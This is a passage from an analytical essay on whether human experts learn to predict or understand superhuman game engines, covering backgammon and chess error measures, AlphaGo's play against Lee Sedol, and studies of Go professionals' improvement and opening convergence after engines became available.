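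A program can pick good moves even when its evaluations of positions are inaccurate. Tesauro reported that TD-Gammon's evaluations were commonly off by a tenth of a point or more, although good moves often differ by much less than that. The moves available in one position lead to similar positions, so the network misjudges them all by about the same amount and still ranks the moves correctly. A player who studied with the program could therefore learn to predict its moves well and still be misled by its evaluations.

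### Rating players by their error

Rollouts also gave backgammon players a way to grade one another. A novice with lucky dice can beat a champion over an evening, but a program can measure skill by adding up the loss on each decision. According to *Skill v luck in determining backgammon winners* (freerangestats.info, 2016), players usually call a loss of 0.020 points in one turn an error and a loss of 0.080 a blunder.

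The standard measure today is the Performance Rating, or PR. *Confidence intervals for PR* (Madsen, 2025) defines it as the average error per decision, leaving out forced and trivial plays. By convention, players multiply this average by 500, so a PR of 2.61 means a loss of about 0.005 points per decision. A player who made one blunder of 0.080 in every fifteen decisions and played the rest perfectly would have about that average.

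Players reorganised their training around the measure. *The Chaos of the Dice* (Khatchadourian, 2013) describes Michihito Kageyama, then ranked fourth in the world, who kept a database of 10,000 positions and reviewed thirty each morning. At that pace one pass takes eleven months, and backgammon has more than 10^20 positions, so the drill can only help if its lessons carry over to other positions. Matvey Natanzon, known as Falafel and then ranked first, had no patience for memorising. He made small mistakes early in the game but excelled in the complicated middle, where, Kageyama said, he was "just seeing it". Since the two players trained so differently, memorised engine moves alone are unlikely to explain how both got near the top.

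Khatchadourian also watched Natanzon and an opponent, Carter Mattig, bet fifty dollars on whether a computer analysis would support one of Natanzon's moves. A long record of such bets would be a good test of whether experts can predict an engine, because each player commits to a prediction before seeing the result and loses money by being overconfident.

It is hard to establish how far the best players' error has fallen since 1992, because an apparent improvement could come from a change of software or tournament format. According to GNU Backgammon's *Overall rating*, Snowie 4 divided a player's total error by all the moves of both players, while GNU Backgammon, a free program, divides it by the player's non-trivial decisions. In about 300 matches, this made GNU's figures 1.4 times higher on average. Error rates also vary with match length. The player who wrote *Normalizing Errors* had an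 error rate of 1.71 in one-point matches and about 3.4 to 3.7 in longer ones, and the opponents' rates also nearly doubled.

The limited evidence suggests that experts' beliefs have changed a lot, but that the lowest error rates have changed little in recent years. *Where Magriel erred* lists the major mistakes that software has found in Paul Magriel's *Backgammon* (1976), which many players still regard as the game's bible. The Ultimate Backgammon Championship now awards one point for winning a match and another for playing it more accurately than the opponent. A finalist named Ueda lost in 2020 despite an average error rate of 2.61, which was still among the lowest on the championship's list in 2026, according to Backgammon Galaxy. One player's figure from one final is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that top players' error rates have kept falling quickly.

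### How often grandmasters choose the engine's move

In chess, Regan's method of calculating a player's expected match rate needs no knowledge of the game beyond the engine's value for each legal move. If the best move has probability p₁, then a move whose value is lower by δ has probability

pᵢ = p₁ ^ exp((δ/s)^c)

and the probabilities of all the legal moves must add up to 1. The parameter s stands for sensitivity, and a player with a lower s notices smaller differences in value. The parameter c stands for consistency, and a higher c makes large blunders rarer. Regan also shrinks value differences when one side is well ahead, because people then care less about them, much as a shopper who would notice ten kronor on a pub lunch ignores it on a car.

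Suppose there are only two legal moves, with s = 0.1 pawns and c = 0.5. If the moves are equal, the player chooses each half the time. If the second is 0.1 pawns worse, the player finds the better one 67% of the time. This rises to 80% for a gap of 0.4 pawns and 95% for a gap of 1.6. So when one move is clearly better than the rest, a player's matching the engine is weak evidence of anything, as the Kramnik accusations had shown.

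Regan fitted the two parameters to games in which both players had nearly the same rating, such as 2690 to 2710. He left out the first eight moves and positions where one side was more than three pawns ahead. Adding up p₁ over a game gives the expected match rate. Running the model in reverse estimates a rating from a set of moves.

In *Depth of Satisficing*, Regan and Biswas (2015) examined a gap in the model. An engine revises its values as it searches deeper, and some of the best moves look poor until the search is deep. Players rated about 2700 found the engine's best move 70% of the time when its value hardly rose with depth, but 30% when it rose a lot. Traps are moves that look good until the engine searches deeper. In the 2008 world championship match, Kramnik made a capture that Stockfish 6 rated as good for him at depths 9 to 14. At depth 15, the engine found the knight move with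 which Viswanathan Anand won the game.

| Who is compared | Same move | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners and an engine | over 40% | Regan and Biswas |
| A grandmaster and Rybka 3 (predicted by the model for 71 moves) | 60% | Regan |
| 2700-rated players, best move good from the start | 70% | Regan and Biswas |
| 2700-rated players, best move good only at depth | 30% | Regan and Biswas |
| Strongest Leela and Stockfish at depth 15 | 47% | McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg |
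| Strongest Leela and a network imitating 1900-rated amateurs | 63% | McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg |

These rates come from different engines and different sets of positions, so small differences between them mean little. Still, grandmasters seem to agree with an engine about as often as two strong engines agree with each other. Ties make some disagreement unavoidable. Regan (2016), in *Statistical Pitfalls and Lessons from a Model of Human Decision-Making at Chess*, notes that two moves tie for the highest value in 8 to 10% of positions. Someone who knew every value exactly but broke ties at random would match the engine only about 95% of the time.

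In the last row, a network trained to imitate club players matched Leela more often than Stockfish did, perhaps partly because its design is copied from Leela's. This also confirms that match rates are a poor measure of strength. The split between 70% and 30% is more useful for judging what experts know. A grandmaster guessing an engine's moves will probably do well when a move's merit shows early and badly when it shows late, but forecasts would be most useful for the moves whose merit shows late.

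### Whether chess players have improved

Regan compared players of equal rating across 1976–1979, 1991–1994 and 2006–2009, and found little or no difference in the quality of their moves. Two players had ratings above 2700 in the 1970s, and 44 did in September 2012. If a given rating still reflects the same quality of play, far more people now play that well.

Better opening preparation could explain the improvement instead, because players can memorise an engine's moves at home and play them at the board. Regan repeated the comparison using only moves 17 to 32 and got similar results. Preparation sometimes runs past move 17, so it may still account for some of the improvement, but probably not most of it.

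Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2020) covered a longer period, comparing moves from more than 24,000 professional games over 125 years with an engine's choices. They found that performance rose over time and that later generations played better than earlier ones at the same age. The rise began long before anyone could study with an engine. *Exact, Exacting*, a study of world championship games by the chess site Lichess, finds that Emanuel Lasker and José Raúl Capablanca had brought loss per move down to roughly its modern pre-computer level by the early twentieth century. Loss per move fell further from about 2007 and varied less from game to game.

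Lichess credits engines for that last drop, and the timing is consistent with this. But world championship players have months and a team of assistants to prepare for one known opponent, so memorised engine moves should matter more in their games than in the tournaments Regan studied. None of these data show whether players understand why an engine rates a move highest or only remember the move.

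### Fortresses

Players did learn to predict reliably that engines would misjudge fortresses, positions in which the side with less material can hold out indefinitely. The simplest has a king, a bishop and a pawn on the edge of the board against a bare king. If the bishop cannot control the square where the pawn would promote, and the defending king reaches that corner, the attacker can never drive it out and the game is drawn. An engine that counts material and has no special rule for this ending will score the attacker as more than four pawns ahead, however deep it searches.

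Fortresses with more pieces work the same way, as Nakamura's blockade against Rybka did. Strong players learned to ask how the side ahead could break through, and to play on for a while and watch the engine's score. If the advantage is real, the score usually grows as the engine makes progress, but in a fortress it can stay at +3 for dozens of moves.

This is more than a memorised pattern, because the player knows why the engine goes wrong and can recognise the problem in an unfamiliar position. The player can still misjudge a position by missing a sacrifice that breaks an apparent fortress. A flat engine score doesn't rule this out, because the score can be flat either in a dead draw or when the engine hasn't yet found the sacrifice.

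Current engines judge small fortresses exactly if they can consult a tablebase, a stored solution of every position with few pieces. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, explain that programmers build tablebases by working backwards from finished games, and that tablebases for seven pieces already existed. For larger fortresses, engines rely on their evaluation. A neural network trained on results, or on the scores of another such network, can learn that certain blocked positions end in draws, which a count of material cannot show. That should have made the error less common, but extra search still helps little when nothing on the board can change. So when an engine reports a large, unchanging advantage in a locked position, a grandmaster's doubt is still worth checking.

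### Engines predicting people

It is also difficult to predict human moves with a strong engine, which is why Maia, the network trained on amateur games, was built. Chess players already sensed that weakened engines were easier to beat but played no more like humans. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's data supported this, since limiting Stockfish's depth made it weaker but no better at predicting weaker players' moves.

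They trained nine versions of Maia, each on 12 million games from one band of ratings, and each version predicted moves most accurately for players in or near its own band. Letting the network search before answering lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. Search finds better moves, which amateurs often don't play. Giving the network the previous six moves by each side raised its accuracy by about 3 points. Anderson and colleagues had earlier found that, in endings simple enough for a tablebase to judge, the difficulty of the position predicted a blunder much better than the player's rating or remaining time did.

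Maia's successors have passed the 52.9% accuracy it reached in 2020. Carlson (2026) reports in *Matilda* that Maia-3 predicts about 60 to 63% of the moves of online players rated above 2500, a much stronger group than the one in the original study. Carlson's system, Matilda, uses Stockfish to evaluate Maia-3's sixteen most likely moves and learns how to adjust their probabilities. Combined with a profile of the individual player, this improved accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points for players rated 2500 to 2800, but raised it from 61.1% to 68.4% for those rated above 3000.

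An engine's search thus helps predict people's moves only when the players are very strong, possibly because they have studied with engines and remember the answers. Carlson argues instead that they calculate. Search improved the predictions most where Maia-3's first choice failed to a tactical reply and the player avoided it. That supports calculation in sharp positions, but leaves open how much of the players' judgement in quieter positions comes from engine study. The sample is also small, with 105 people left after Carlson removed engine accounts and accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules. The removed accounts had supplied at least three-quarters of the moves at that level.

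## Go professionals and AlphaGo's moves, 2016 to 2020

In January 2016 DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. Go professionals had about six weeks to adjust before the program played Lee Sedol in March, whereas the best chess players had decades to adjust before engines overtook them.

Go players take turns placing a stone on a vacant intersection of a 19-by-19 grid, which starts empty. Black moves first. Stones never move, but a player who fills every empty point next to a group of enemy stones captures and removes the group. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Because moving first is an advantage, White receives extra points, called komi. In the match against Lee, the komi was 7.5 points, and the half point ruled out a draw.

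Lee had only AlphaGo's five games against Fan to judge it by. According to Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master*, he predicted that he would win 5–0, or perhaps 4–1 on a bad day, but he lost 4–1. Fan was not among the world's top 300 players, so AlphaGo's 5–0 win over him did not show how strong it could be. The program had also improved greatly through self-play since then. Lee's forecast may have been reasonable for the version that played Fan. Google wrote that the result also surprised its own team.

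### Move 37

AlphaGo used two neural networks to guide its search. A value network estimated the chance of winning from a position, and a policy network suggested which moves to examine. DeepMind first trained the policy network to imitate human players, using 30 million positions from their games, so it could also estimate how likely a human was to play a given move.

In the second game, Lee placed a stone on the right side of the board. Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional commentating in English, expected AlphaGo to support its stones in the lower right, but it played diagonally next to Lee's stone, on the fifth line from the edge. Players value corners and edges most, and this move seemed to invite Lee to wall off the whole right side. According to Regan's *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* (2016), Redmond thought somebody had transmitted the move wrongly. Lee took more than 15 minutes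 to reply. In *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, a forum thread started that day by a player called emeraldemon, one participant had heard that Gu Li and other Chinese professionals laughed at a move, apparently this one. This is hearsay, but it is consistent with Redmond's reaction.

According to DeepMind's data, a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing the move. Anyone who forecast AlphaGo's play by asking what a professional would do would have given it a similar probability, for a penalty of 13.3 bits under the scoring rule described earlier. Spreading the probability evenly over the roughly 325 vacant points would have brought a penalty of only 8.3 bits, so relying on expert knowledge of Go made the forecast of this move worse. That knowledge would still have helped over a whole game, since professionals would also have chosen many of AlphaGo's moves.

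It was harder to tell how good the move was. Regan notes that it didn't win the game by itself and that an expert commentary had Lee ahead for several stretches afterwards, but AlphaGo's evaluation reportedly showed a steady advantage in the last quarter of the game. Regan asks who except AlphaGo could settle the disagreement. Its developers couldn't at the time. The Future of Life Institute reported that around the middle of the game the program's estimate was confident, while the DeepMind team "wasn't very confident". Better evidence came from a later engine, KataGo. In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo adds one exchange of moves first and then chooses the same point. So the move was probably more than a quirk of one program, although two engines that both learned through self-play could share a mistake.

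### Why AlphaGo gave points away

AlphaGo also played moves that gave up points for no apparent reason, usually when it was ahead. It did this because it was built to maximise its probability of winning, regardless of the margin. In an example from Scientific American, AlphaGo would choose a 90% chance of winning by two stones over an 85% chance of winning by fifty.

A player who wanted the largest average margin would take the second option, the ambitious one. If a loss is by L points under either option, the average margin is 0.90 × 2 − 0.10 × L for the safe option and 0.85 × 50 − 0.15 × L for the ambitious one. The ambitious option has the higher average unless L is above 814, which is more than twice the 361 points on the board. Human players like a big lead because it protects them against their own later mistakes, according to IEEE Spectrum's *AlphaGo Wins Final Game In Match Against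 Champion Go Player*. A program that rarely errs in the endgame needs less protection. When several moves are almost certain to win, their estimated win probabilities barely differ, so the program may pick one that gives up a few points.

The final margin is therefore a poor guide to how close a game was. In May 2017 AlphaGo won its first game against Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player in the world, by half a point. A program that is indifferent to the margin could finish half a point ahead after leading comfortably for hours, whereas the same result between two humans would suggest a very even game. For the same reason, measuring loss per move in points would count many errors by AlphaGo whenever it was safely ahead, while measuring it in win probability would count almost none.

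An observer who knew that AlphaGo gave up points when ahead could also wrongly take its weak moves as a sign that it was winning. In the fourth game, which Lee won, AlphaGo played several weak moves as it began to lose. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo team, said that the program had not predicted a move by Lee and had to start replanning. IEEE Spectrum remarks that one might otherwise blame AlphaGo's tendency to play safe, slack moves.

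### Fan Hui's year of sparring

Fan Hui was better placed than most people to learn to predict AlphaGo. According to Quartz, he played against it nearly every day for a year after it defeated him. He also wrote commentaries on its games for DeepMind, which gave him access to AlphaGo's win rates and the continuations it had considered. His commentaries still record many occasions when AlphaGo surprised him, although he was in effect working for its owner and openly admired the program.

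Fan succeeded most clearly at judging AlphaGo's evaluation from its style of play. He had noticed that once its estimated win rate reached about 70%, AlphaGo took fewer risks and stopped trying to increase its lead. In the first game against Lee, he saw AlphaGo's 80th move and wrote "Statement of victory!" in his notebook. He then checked the win rate, which was 74%.

Fan says he made his prediction before he saw the answer. He also understood why the pattern held, since he wrote that AlphaGo pursued the most certain victory, not the biggest. That understanding should let him apply the rule to positions he had never seen, as chess players can with their understanding of fortresses. But this is one successful prediction, reported by Fan himself, and he does not say how many he got wrong. The rule would also stop working if the programmers changed AlphaGo's goal, and Quartz points out that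 they could make it seek the largest possible margin.

The rule was hard to apply in the fifth game. At move 58 AlphaGo made an exchange that let one of its own groups die, although live commentators had already found a way to save it. In his commentary in *Challenge Match*, Fan asks whether this was another blunder like those of game 4. He could answer only by looking at AlphaGo's win rate, which had hardly moved. By move 68 it was above 70%, and he concluded that the dead stones had brought compensation elsewhere. The unchanged win rate is weaker evidence than he suggests. It shows that AlphaGo evaluated the exchange as losing little, but the win rate would also have stayed the same if AlphaGo had overlooked something. The rest of the game supports Fan's view better, because the dead stones helped AlphaGo make a large profit at the bottom of the board and it went on to win.

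Fan was much less successful at predicting individual moves, as Vinge's principle allows. He wrote that AlphaGo's 40th move in the same game, a jump that loosely connected its groups on both sides of the board, "surpassed our imagination", though everyone agreed it was right once they saw it.

In the same commentary, Fan also examines a line that Lee could have played at move 43. Nearly every published commentary predicted the same reply from AlphaGo, but AlphaGo's data showed that it had planned a different move. Fan cautions that AlphaGo might have changed its move if the position had arisen. Even so, the commentators' close study of the position and their agreement made their prediction look more reliable than it was.

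Experts misjudged AlphaGo's evaluations too, sometimes by a wide margin. Fan's *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo* covers a game that the program played against itself, which he analysed with the world champions Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang. After about 80 moves, Gu and Zhou called the game "totally one-sided" in White's favour, while AlphaGo put White's chance of winning at 51.5%. Its estimate later swung to 56% for Black before White won. White's win doesn't show whose evaluation was right, since White wins about half of all games from a 51.5% position. But a prediction of AlphaGo's evaluation based on Gu's and Zhou's would have been far off.

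The three also spent several hours on White's 136th move in that game. They found a reason for it, Zhou found a reply that seemed to refute that reason, and they then saw that White would lose nothing even after the reply. For some moves Fan could consult AlphaGo's planned continuation, which in one case ran for 69 moves. For others he regretted that they could not see its internal variations. They had to work out a reason for the move themselves, without knowing whether AlphaGo's search had found the same one.

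AlphaGo was also changing while Fan trained against it. According to Fortune (2017), Ke Jie thought it had played much like a human in 2016 but like a "God of Go" a year later. So familiarity with the 2016 version was partly out of date by the time AlphaGo's next opponent could use it.

### Copying AlphaGo's openings

Other professionals had to learn mainly from game records, and they quickly began copying AlphaGo's openings. The best-known example is the early 3-3 invasion, in which a player enters a corner that the opponent holds with a single stone. The invader takes the corner territory, but the textbook sequence gives the opponent a strong wall facing the rest of the board, so the standard advice was not to invade during the opening. AlphaGo left out the last exchanges of that sequence, which kept the wall weaker but left the corner slightly unsettled. By April 2017, when *Innovations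 of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) described the idea, at least one professional had tried it in an official game, and Kim Jiseok, one of Korea's leading players, had won a tournament game with another of AlphaGo's new corner sequences.

In October 2017, Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* reported that professionals were experimenting with the invasion without clearly consistent success, perhaps because they did not know how best to follow it up. Redmond, who had by then spent four months studying games that AlphaGo had played against itself, said that people learn Go through stories about what each move is for, and that many players gave up trying to find such a story for AlphaGo's openings.

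Redmond also suspected that humans might still be better than AlphaGo in a few joseki that they had analysed for generations. He could not check this prediction about where the engine would make mistakes, because both copies of AlphaGo avoided those joseki, and he had only game records, so he could not test the program on those positions.

### Whether professionals' moves improved

To measure what professionals gained from AlphaGo, Shin, Kim and Kim collected 1.3 million moves that 357 Korean professionals played against one another between January 2014 and March 2020. They used the open-source engine Leela Zero to estimate how much each move lowered the player's win probability.

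They divided the data at March 2016, when AlphaGo beat Lee, and at October 2017, when Leela Zero's developers released it to the public. Similar programs followed, along with tools such as Lizzie that let players explore an engine's analysis. A player could enter any position and see several candidate moves, the win probability after each, and the continuation the engine predicted. The player could also try a different move and see how much it lowered the win probability and how the engine would respond.

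Loss per move hardly changed between the two dates, then fell clearly but gradually after October 2017. Shin and colleagues found the same trend when they tracked players' monthly averages over the first 50 moves of a game and controlled for differences between players. Stronger players appearing in more of the later games therefore does not fully explain the fall.

Nearly all the improvement came in moves 1 to 50. From move 51 to move 140, the averages were nearly the same before AlphaGo and after the open-source programs, even though players lost the most per move in the middle of the game and so had the most room to improve there. The figures for the last part of a game are less reliable, because Leela Zero's evaluations used the Chinese komi and the players had used other rules.

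The players may have improved for reasons other than the programs, which a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out. Shin and colleagues therefore formed a comparison group of players whom South Korea's military service had kept from the programs for at least six months. Men there must serve for 18 to 24 months before they turn 29. Professionals in service could enter at most one tournament a month and lacked the time and computers to study with an engine. The estimates below subtract the change in the comparison group from the change among players who were not serving, so a negative number means that players with access improved more. The last row repeats the comparison with players who served in 2015, before any such program existed.

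| Period | Difference in loss per move (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| After AlphaGo's match, before open-source programs | −0.08 | 0.13 |
| After open-source programs | −0.28 | 0.09 |
| Check on military service, before AlphaGo's match | +0.08 | 0.09 |

Only the middle estimate is statistically significant, and it is modest. The professional who later admitted to cheating with an engine in one game lost 1.33 percentage points less per move in that game's opening than in other games, nearly five times the middle estimate. Two years of access to engines gave professionals only part of the improvement that comes from using one during a game.

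### Whether access to reasoning made the difference

Shin and colleagues conclude that professionals learned little from AlphaGo's moves and started to improve when they could observe an engine's reasoning. If they are right, this matters a good deal here, because experts would need that reasoning to build a predictive model of an engine. However, the data are also consistent with several other explanations.

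The difference between the estimates for the two periods could easily be chance. It is 0.20, with a standard error of about 0.16 if the estimates are treated as independent, which is only roughly true. The first estimate in the table is imprecise enough to be consistent with an improvement of as much as 0.34 points from AlphaGo's moves alone. The overall trend, in which the fall starts after October 2017, is better evidence for a difference between the periods than the military comparison is.

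Some of the later improvement may also be a delayed effect of games professionals had already seen. They needed time to work out AlphaGo's ideas, test them in tournaments and learn from one another's failures, and the second period lasted 29 months, compared with 19 for the first. The decline was gradual, which is consistent with a delayed effect, whereas an immediate drop in October 2017 would have been hard to explain this way.

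Players also had far fewer games to study in the first period. By September 2016 DeepMind had published five games against Fan, five against Lee and three that AlphaGo played against itself. Another fifty self-play games began to appear only in May 2017, five months before the first period ended. After that, anyone with a suitable computer could generate as many engine games as they liked. A player might learn more from thousands of games than from a few dozen, even without win rates.

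AlphaGo's evaluations were partly public. *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries* (American Go E-Journal, 2016) reports that Fan's commentaries on eight games included the program's real-time assessments and many of the continuations it preferred. If seeing an engine's reasoning were enough, these commentaries should have helped players a little. But a professional who disagreed with AlphaGo could not try another move and see what happened. A Leela Zero user could do that within seconds, including for mistakes from the previous day's tournament game. Feedback on one's own moves is a well-established way to learn, and it seems at least as likely an explanation as seeing the engine's reasoning. The open-source programs introduced both at once, so the study cannot separate their effects.

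The tools also showed less than the word "reasoning" suggests. They displayed the moves an engine searched, the likely continuations and the scores of the resulting positions, but did not explain why one position scored higher than another. A player's loss per move could therefore fall whether the player used the display to understand a move or just memorised the top line and played it in the next tournament.

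The military comparison is good evidence that the new knowledge helped those who could get it, but it does not show whether they got it by using an engine themselves or by copying players who had. Players in service missed the programs, but they also missed conversations with colleagues who were using them. In 2015, when openings changed slowly, missing a year of these conversations probably did little harm, so the check in the table's last row would not reveal the effect of missing them. By 2018, a player who missed a year of them could have missed a whole new set of openings.

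Using Leela Zero to score the moves may also have exaggerated the difference. Players in the second period were studying with Leela Zero and similar programs, so they would score better. Players in the first period were imitating AlphaGo, and where the two engines' evaluations of an opening differed, Leela Zero would have scored a copy of AlphaGo's move as a mistake. Scoring the same moves with several engines would show how much the choice of engine affects the result.

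The lack of improvement after move 50 is better evidence of what the players had learned. Opening positions recur from game to game, so a player can memorise good moves for them, but by move 51 nearly every position is new. If players had learned local heuristics, one would expect their improvement to stop at about that point. Shin and colleagues suggest that the middle game may be too complex and too varied for players to discover general principles. Later studies have looked for memorisation more directly.

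Players could still have gained understanding that this measure misses. Middle-game fighting requires exact calculation, so a player may know what an engine is aiming for but fail to work out how to achieve it. Better openings could also hide progress in the middle game. The same mistake lowers a player's win probability much more in an even game than when one side is far ahead. If both players now reach move 50 without serious errors, more games are still close at that point, and middle-game moves of the same quality as before would show a higher loss. Measuring the loss in points of territory would largely avoid this problem, because a three-point mistake counts as three points whoever is ahead.

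## Whether Go professionals memorised or understood, 2021 to 2026

The Korean data did not show whether professionals had only memorised the engines' openings or had understood something they could not yet use in the harder middle game. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) looked for evidence in a much longer record of more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021.

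Each move's decision quality is 100 minus the percentage points of win probability it loses, so a move that loses 3 points scores 97 and the engine's own choice scores 100. About 40% of the moves were the engine's first choice. Decision quality rose after superhuman engines appeared.

Novelty also rose. Shin, van Opheusden and colleagues defined it as 60 minus the number of the first move that takes a game out of their database, so a game that leaves the database on move 7 has a novelty of 53. Novel moves were also associated with higher decision quality, and they concluded that engines had improved professionals' decisions by making the players more inventive. DeepMind's David Silver told Scientific American it was "amazing to see that human players have adapted so quickly".

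However, the database holds games between people, so a memorised move can count as a novelty. A professional might find a corner sequence on a home computer, memorise it and be the first to play it in a tournament. Novelty and decision quality could therefore rise together even if players were only copying.

### Testing for memorisation

Shin, van Opheusden and colleagues tested for memorisation in several ways. In one test, they looked only at moves that differed from the engine's first choice and found that these had also improved. This rules out the simplest kind of copying, in which players replace some of their own moves with the engine's and play the rest no better than before.

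This does not rule out memorising several moves for the same position. In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, tuesdaybornwhale (2025), a competitive Go player, objects that early positions almost always offer more than ten moves of nearly equal value, and that strong players know the engine's preferences beyond its top choice. Someone who plays a memorised third choice will not match the engine's top choice but will still lose almost nothing.

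Another test left out roughly the first 20 moves, and decision quality had still risen in the later ones. By move 21 the whole-board position is new in about 99% of games, so nobody can have memorised it. This would be fairly convincing evidence against memorisation in chess, where the next move usually depends on the entire board. It is weaker evidence in Go, because players first settle the corners and sides, which have little to do with one another at that stage, and they memorise sequences for each corner separately. tuesdaybornwhale gives the example of a game whose position on move 7 matched none in a database of 80,000 games. By move 36, both players had still made only moves that were memorised in their own part of the board.

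The objection also applies to the remaining test, which found that players' replies had also improved after the opponent left the engine's line. If the opponent's move was one of the ten or so that are nearly as good as the engine's, the player has probably seen it in study and knows an answer. A player with an engine at home can easily prepare this way by trying each plausible deviation and noting the recommended reply.

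The criticism rests on one player's experience. That player estimates that a tournament game requires only five to ten real decisions before move 60, but other players may think for themselves more often. The criticism does show that a position can be new as a whole even when every part of it is familiar, and none of the tests accounts for this. A stricter test would divide the board into regions and score only moves whose local pattern appears in neither human games nor a large collection of engine games.

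A larger limitation is that the data stop at move 60, while a full game lasts about 240 moves. According to tuesdaybornwhale, the cut-off was based on the earlier finding that professionals had not improved beyond that point. The tests for memorisation therefore covered only the stage of the game where memorising works best. They could not show whether players maintain a higher standard after their prepared moves run out, which would be the most direct evidence of understanding.

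### The size of the gain

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, measured the change over a shorter period. They scored 749,190 moves by 1,241 professionals in 24,973 major games from 2015 to 2019. Before engines became available, the average move lowered the player's win probability by 2.47 percentage points compared with the engine's choice. Afterwards the average loss fell by about 0.76 points, or 30%.

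Players also played the engine's first choice more often and made fewer and smaller errors. Choi and colleagues counted a move as an error if the win probability dropped by 10 percentage points or more from the move before. Most of the improvement came from fewer such errors and a smaller worst error in each game. Avoiding large errors helps a player, but it takes less knowledge of an engine than predicting its moves. A player can learn that engines rate a certain exchange poorly, and stop playing it, without knowing what the engine would play instead.

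The effect was strongest early in the game. The totals come to exactly 30 moves per game, about an eighth of a full game, so Choi and colleagues must have scored a fixed sample from each game. Their results, like those of the tests for memorisation, probably provide little evidence about the later middle game.

A loss in win probability can be converted roughly into territory. On tuesdaybornwhale's computer, an engine gives White a 60% chance of winning from the empty board when komi is 7.5 points and 44% when it is 6.5. One point of territory is therefore worth about 10 to 20 percentage points of win probability early in an even game. At that rate, an improvement of 0.76 percentage points per move is worth between 0.04 and 0.08 points of territory, or one to two points over 30 of a player's moves. That would be a real advantage over an otherwise equal opponent who had not studied with an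 engine, but it cancels out if both players have.

The drop is also nearly three times the 0.28 percentage points that the Korean military-service comparison attributed to access. The two studies used different players and moves, so their estimates need not agree. Players in military service could still copy new openings from published games, so subtracting their improvement, as the Korean comparison did, would remove that part of the gain. A before-and-after comparison includes it, along with the effects of anything else that changed in those years.

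Players of all skill levels improved, but less skilled players gained more, as did younger ones. Early chess computers, by contrast, mainly helped players weaker than the machines. By 2017 the best Go engines were stronger than every human player. Choi and colleagues attribute the age difference to younger players being more open to engines and better able to use them. Younger players may also have had better memories and fewer old openings to unlearn, so the age difference is not evidence that they understood rather than memorised.

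### Fewer corner sequences

If players memorise moves from the same source, their games should become more alike. In *The dual edges of AI* (2025), Choi, Kang and colleagues looked for this in nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021. They defined a pattern as the first eight alternating moves in one corner, which covers the start of most joseki, and found 80,952 different patterns.

| Measure | Before 2017 | Highest level afterwards |
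|---|---|---|
| Share of the pattern most common after 2017 | about 0% | 18.7% |
| Combined share of the four most common patterns | 8–13% | 37% |
| Concentration index | about 0.005 | about 0.05 |

The concentration index, the sum of the squared shares of all patterns, is the chance that two corners picked at random from the same year follow the same eight moves. It rose from about 1 in 200 to 1 in 20.

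This convergence makes corner play far easier to predict. A player who predicted each move with 40% accuracy would get eight in a row right about once in 1,500 tries. Someone who always guessed the most common pattern would, at that pattern's peak, have been right almost one time in five. These figures come from professionals' games rather than engines' games, but the professionals had taken most of the new patterns from engines. Much of a professional's ability to predict an engine's opening moves could therefore come from knowing this small repertoire.

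Players now spend less time on these patterns and more on the later part of the game, which nobody can prepare. This supports tuesdaybornwhale's claim that experts play the opening largely on autopilot. Players would also spend less time on the patterns if they understood them well enough to play them without thinking.

The best players converged the most. By 2021, the ten leading patterns made up 66.8% of those played by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6% of those played by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues take this as evidence of understanding. They argue that because engines do not explain their moves, only a very strong player can work out why a pattern is good and how to continue from it. This seems plausible for the continuation, since a player who copies a corner sequence without knowing what to do next will soon get into trouble. But top players also have more reason to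 prepare thoroughly, and they face opponents who have done the same. Both would produce convergence even if players only memorised the patterns.

Top players adopted the engines' patterns most fully, but less skilled players improved their moves the most. This might suggest that adopting the patterns was not the only source of improvement. However, weaker professionals may have improved more simply because they had worse moves to replace.

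Both papers date the change to February 2017, when the Go program Leela became public. That early version was closer in strength to leading European players than to AlphaGo, and its superhuman successor, Leela Zero, did not come out until October. DeepMind published fifty AlphaGo self-play games between the two releases. The new patterns could therefore have come from those games as well as from engines that players used at home, and yearly shares cannot separate the two sources.

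Beheim (2025) found a similar pattern in professional openings. Opening strategies changed fastest shortly after AlphaGo and then stabilised, according to the summary in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026). While openings are stable, a player's knowledge of what engines recommend will stay accurate for longer than the backgammon players' rule about splitting did, but players will seldom find out whether that knowledge would still be accurate if the engine changed.

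### Recognising a move and finding it

The Go player tuesdaybornwhale thinks the data suggest that professionals can copy an engine's patterns but do not understand them well enough to play better afterwards. The player had expected humans to be getting a little stronger, and was discouraged to see no progress after move 60. The player suggests that one reason is that studying with an engine tempts people to stop thinking, and gives the example of an old acquaintance who had reached the highest rank on a Go server. He explained in detail how he had improved by studying with AI, but his games showed that he was using an engine in every one.

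Other cheats seem to have believed similar things about themselves. One online Go school ran an unrated practice league without prizes from 2020. Its teachers later estimated that about half the students had used an engine in at least one game, and that a tenth did so habitually. Many had got stuck on a hard move and looked up the answer on a second screen. When they confessed, they said they had stayed in control of their play and had used the engine to improve.

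Their mistake is easy to make without cheating. As Vinge's principle allows, a player can recognise a good move without being able to find it, just as a mathematics student can follow every step of a proof and be unable to write a similar one. A player who reviews a game with an engine sees its move, follows the continuation and finds that it makes sense, and so may overestimate their chance of finding such a move next time. This is more likely because the player already knows that the move is good and only has to think of a reason.

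These stories are about amateurs. Professionals have strong incentives to notice when their study isn't working, because they must play without help against opponents who will punish their mistakes. Most also review their own tournament games, which directs them to moves they got wrong. But a professional can see the correct move after every mistake, agree with it, and still make the same kind of mistake in the next game.

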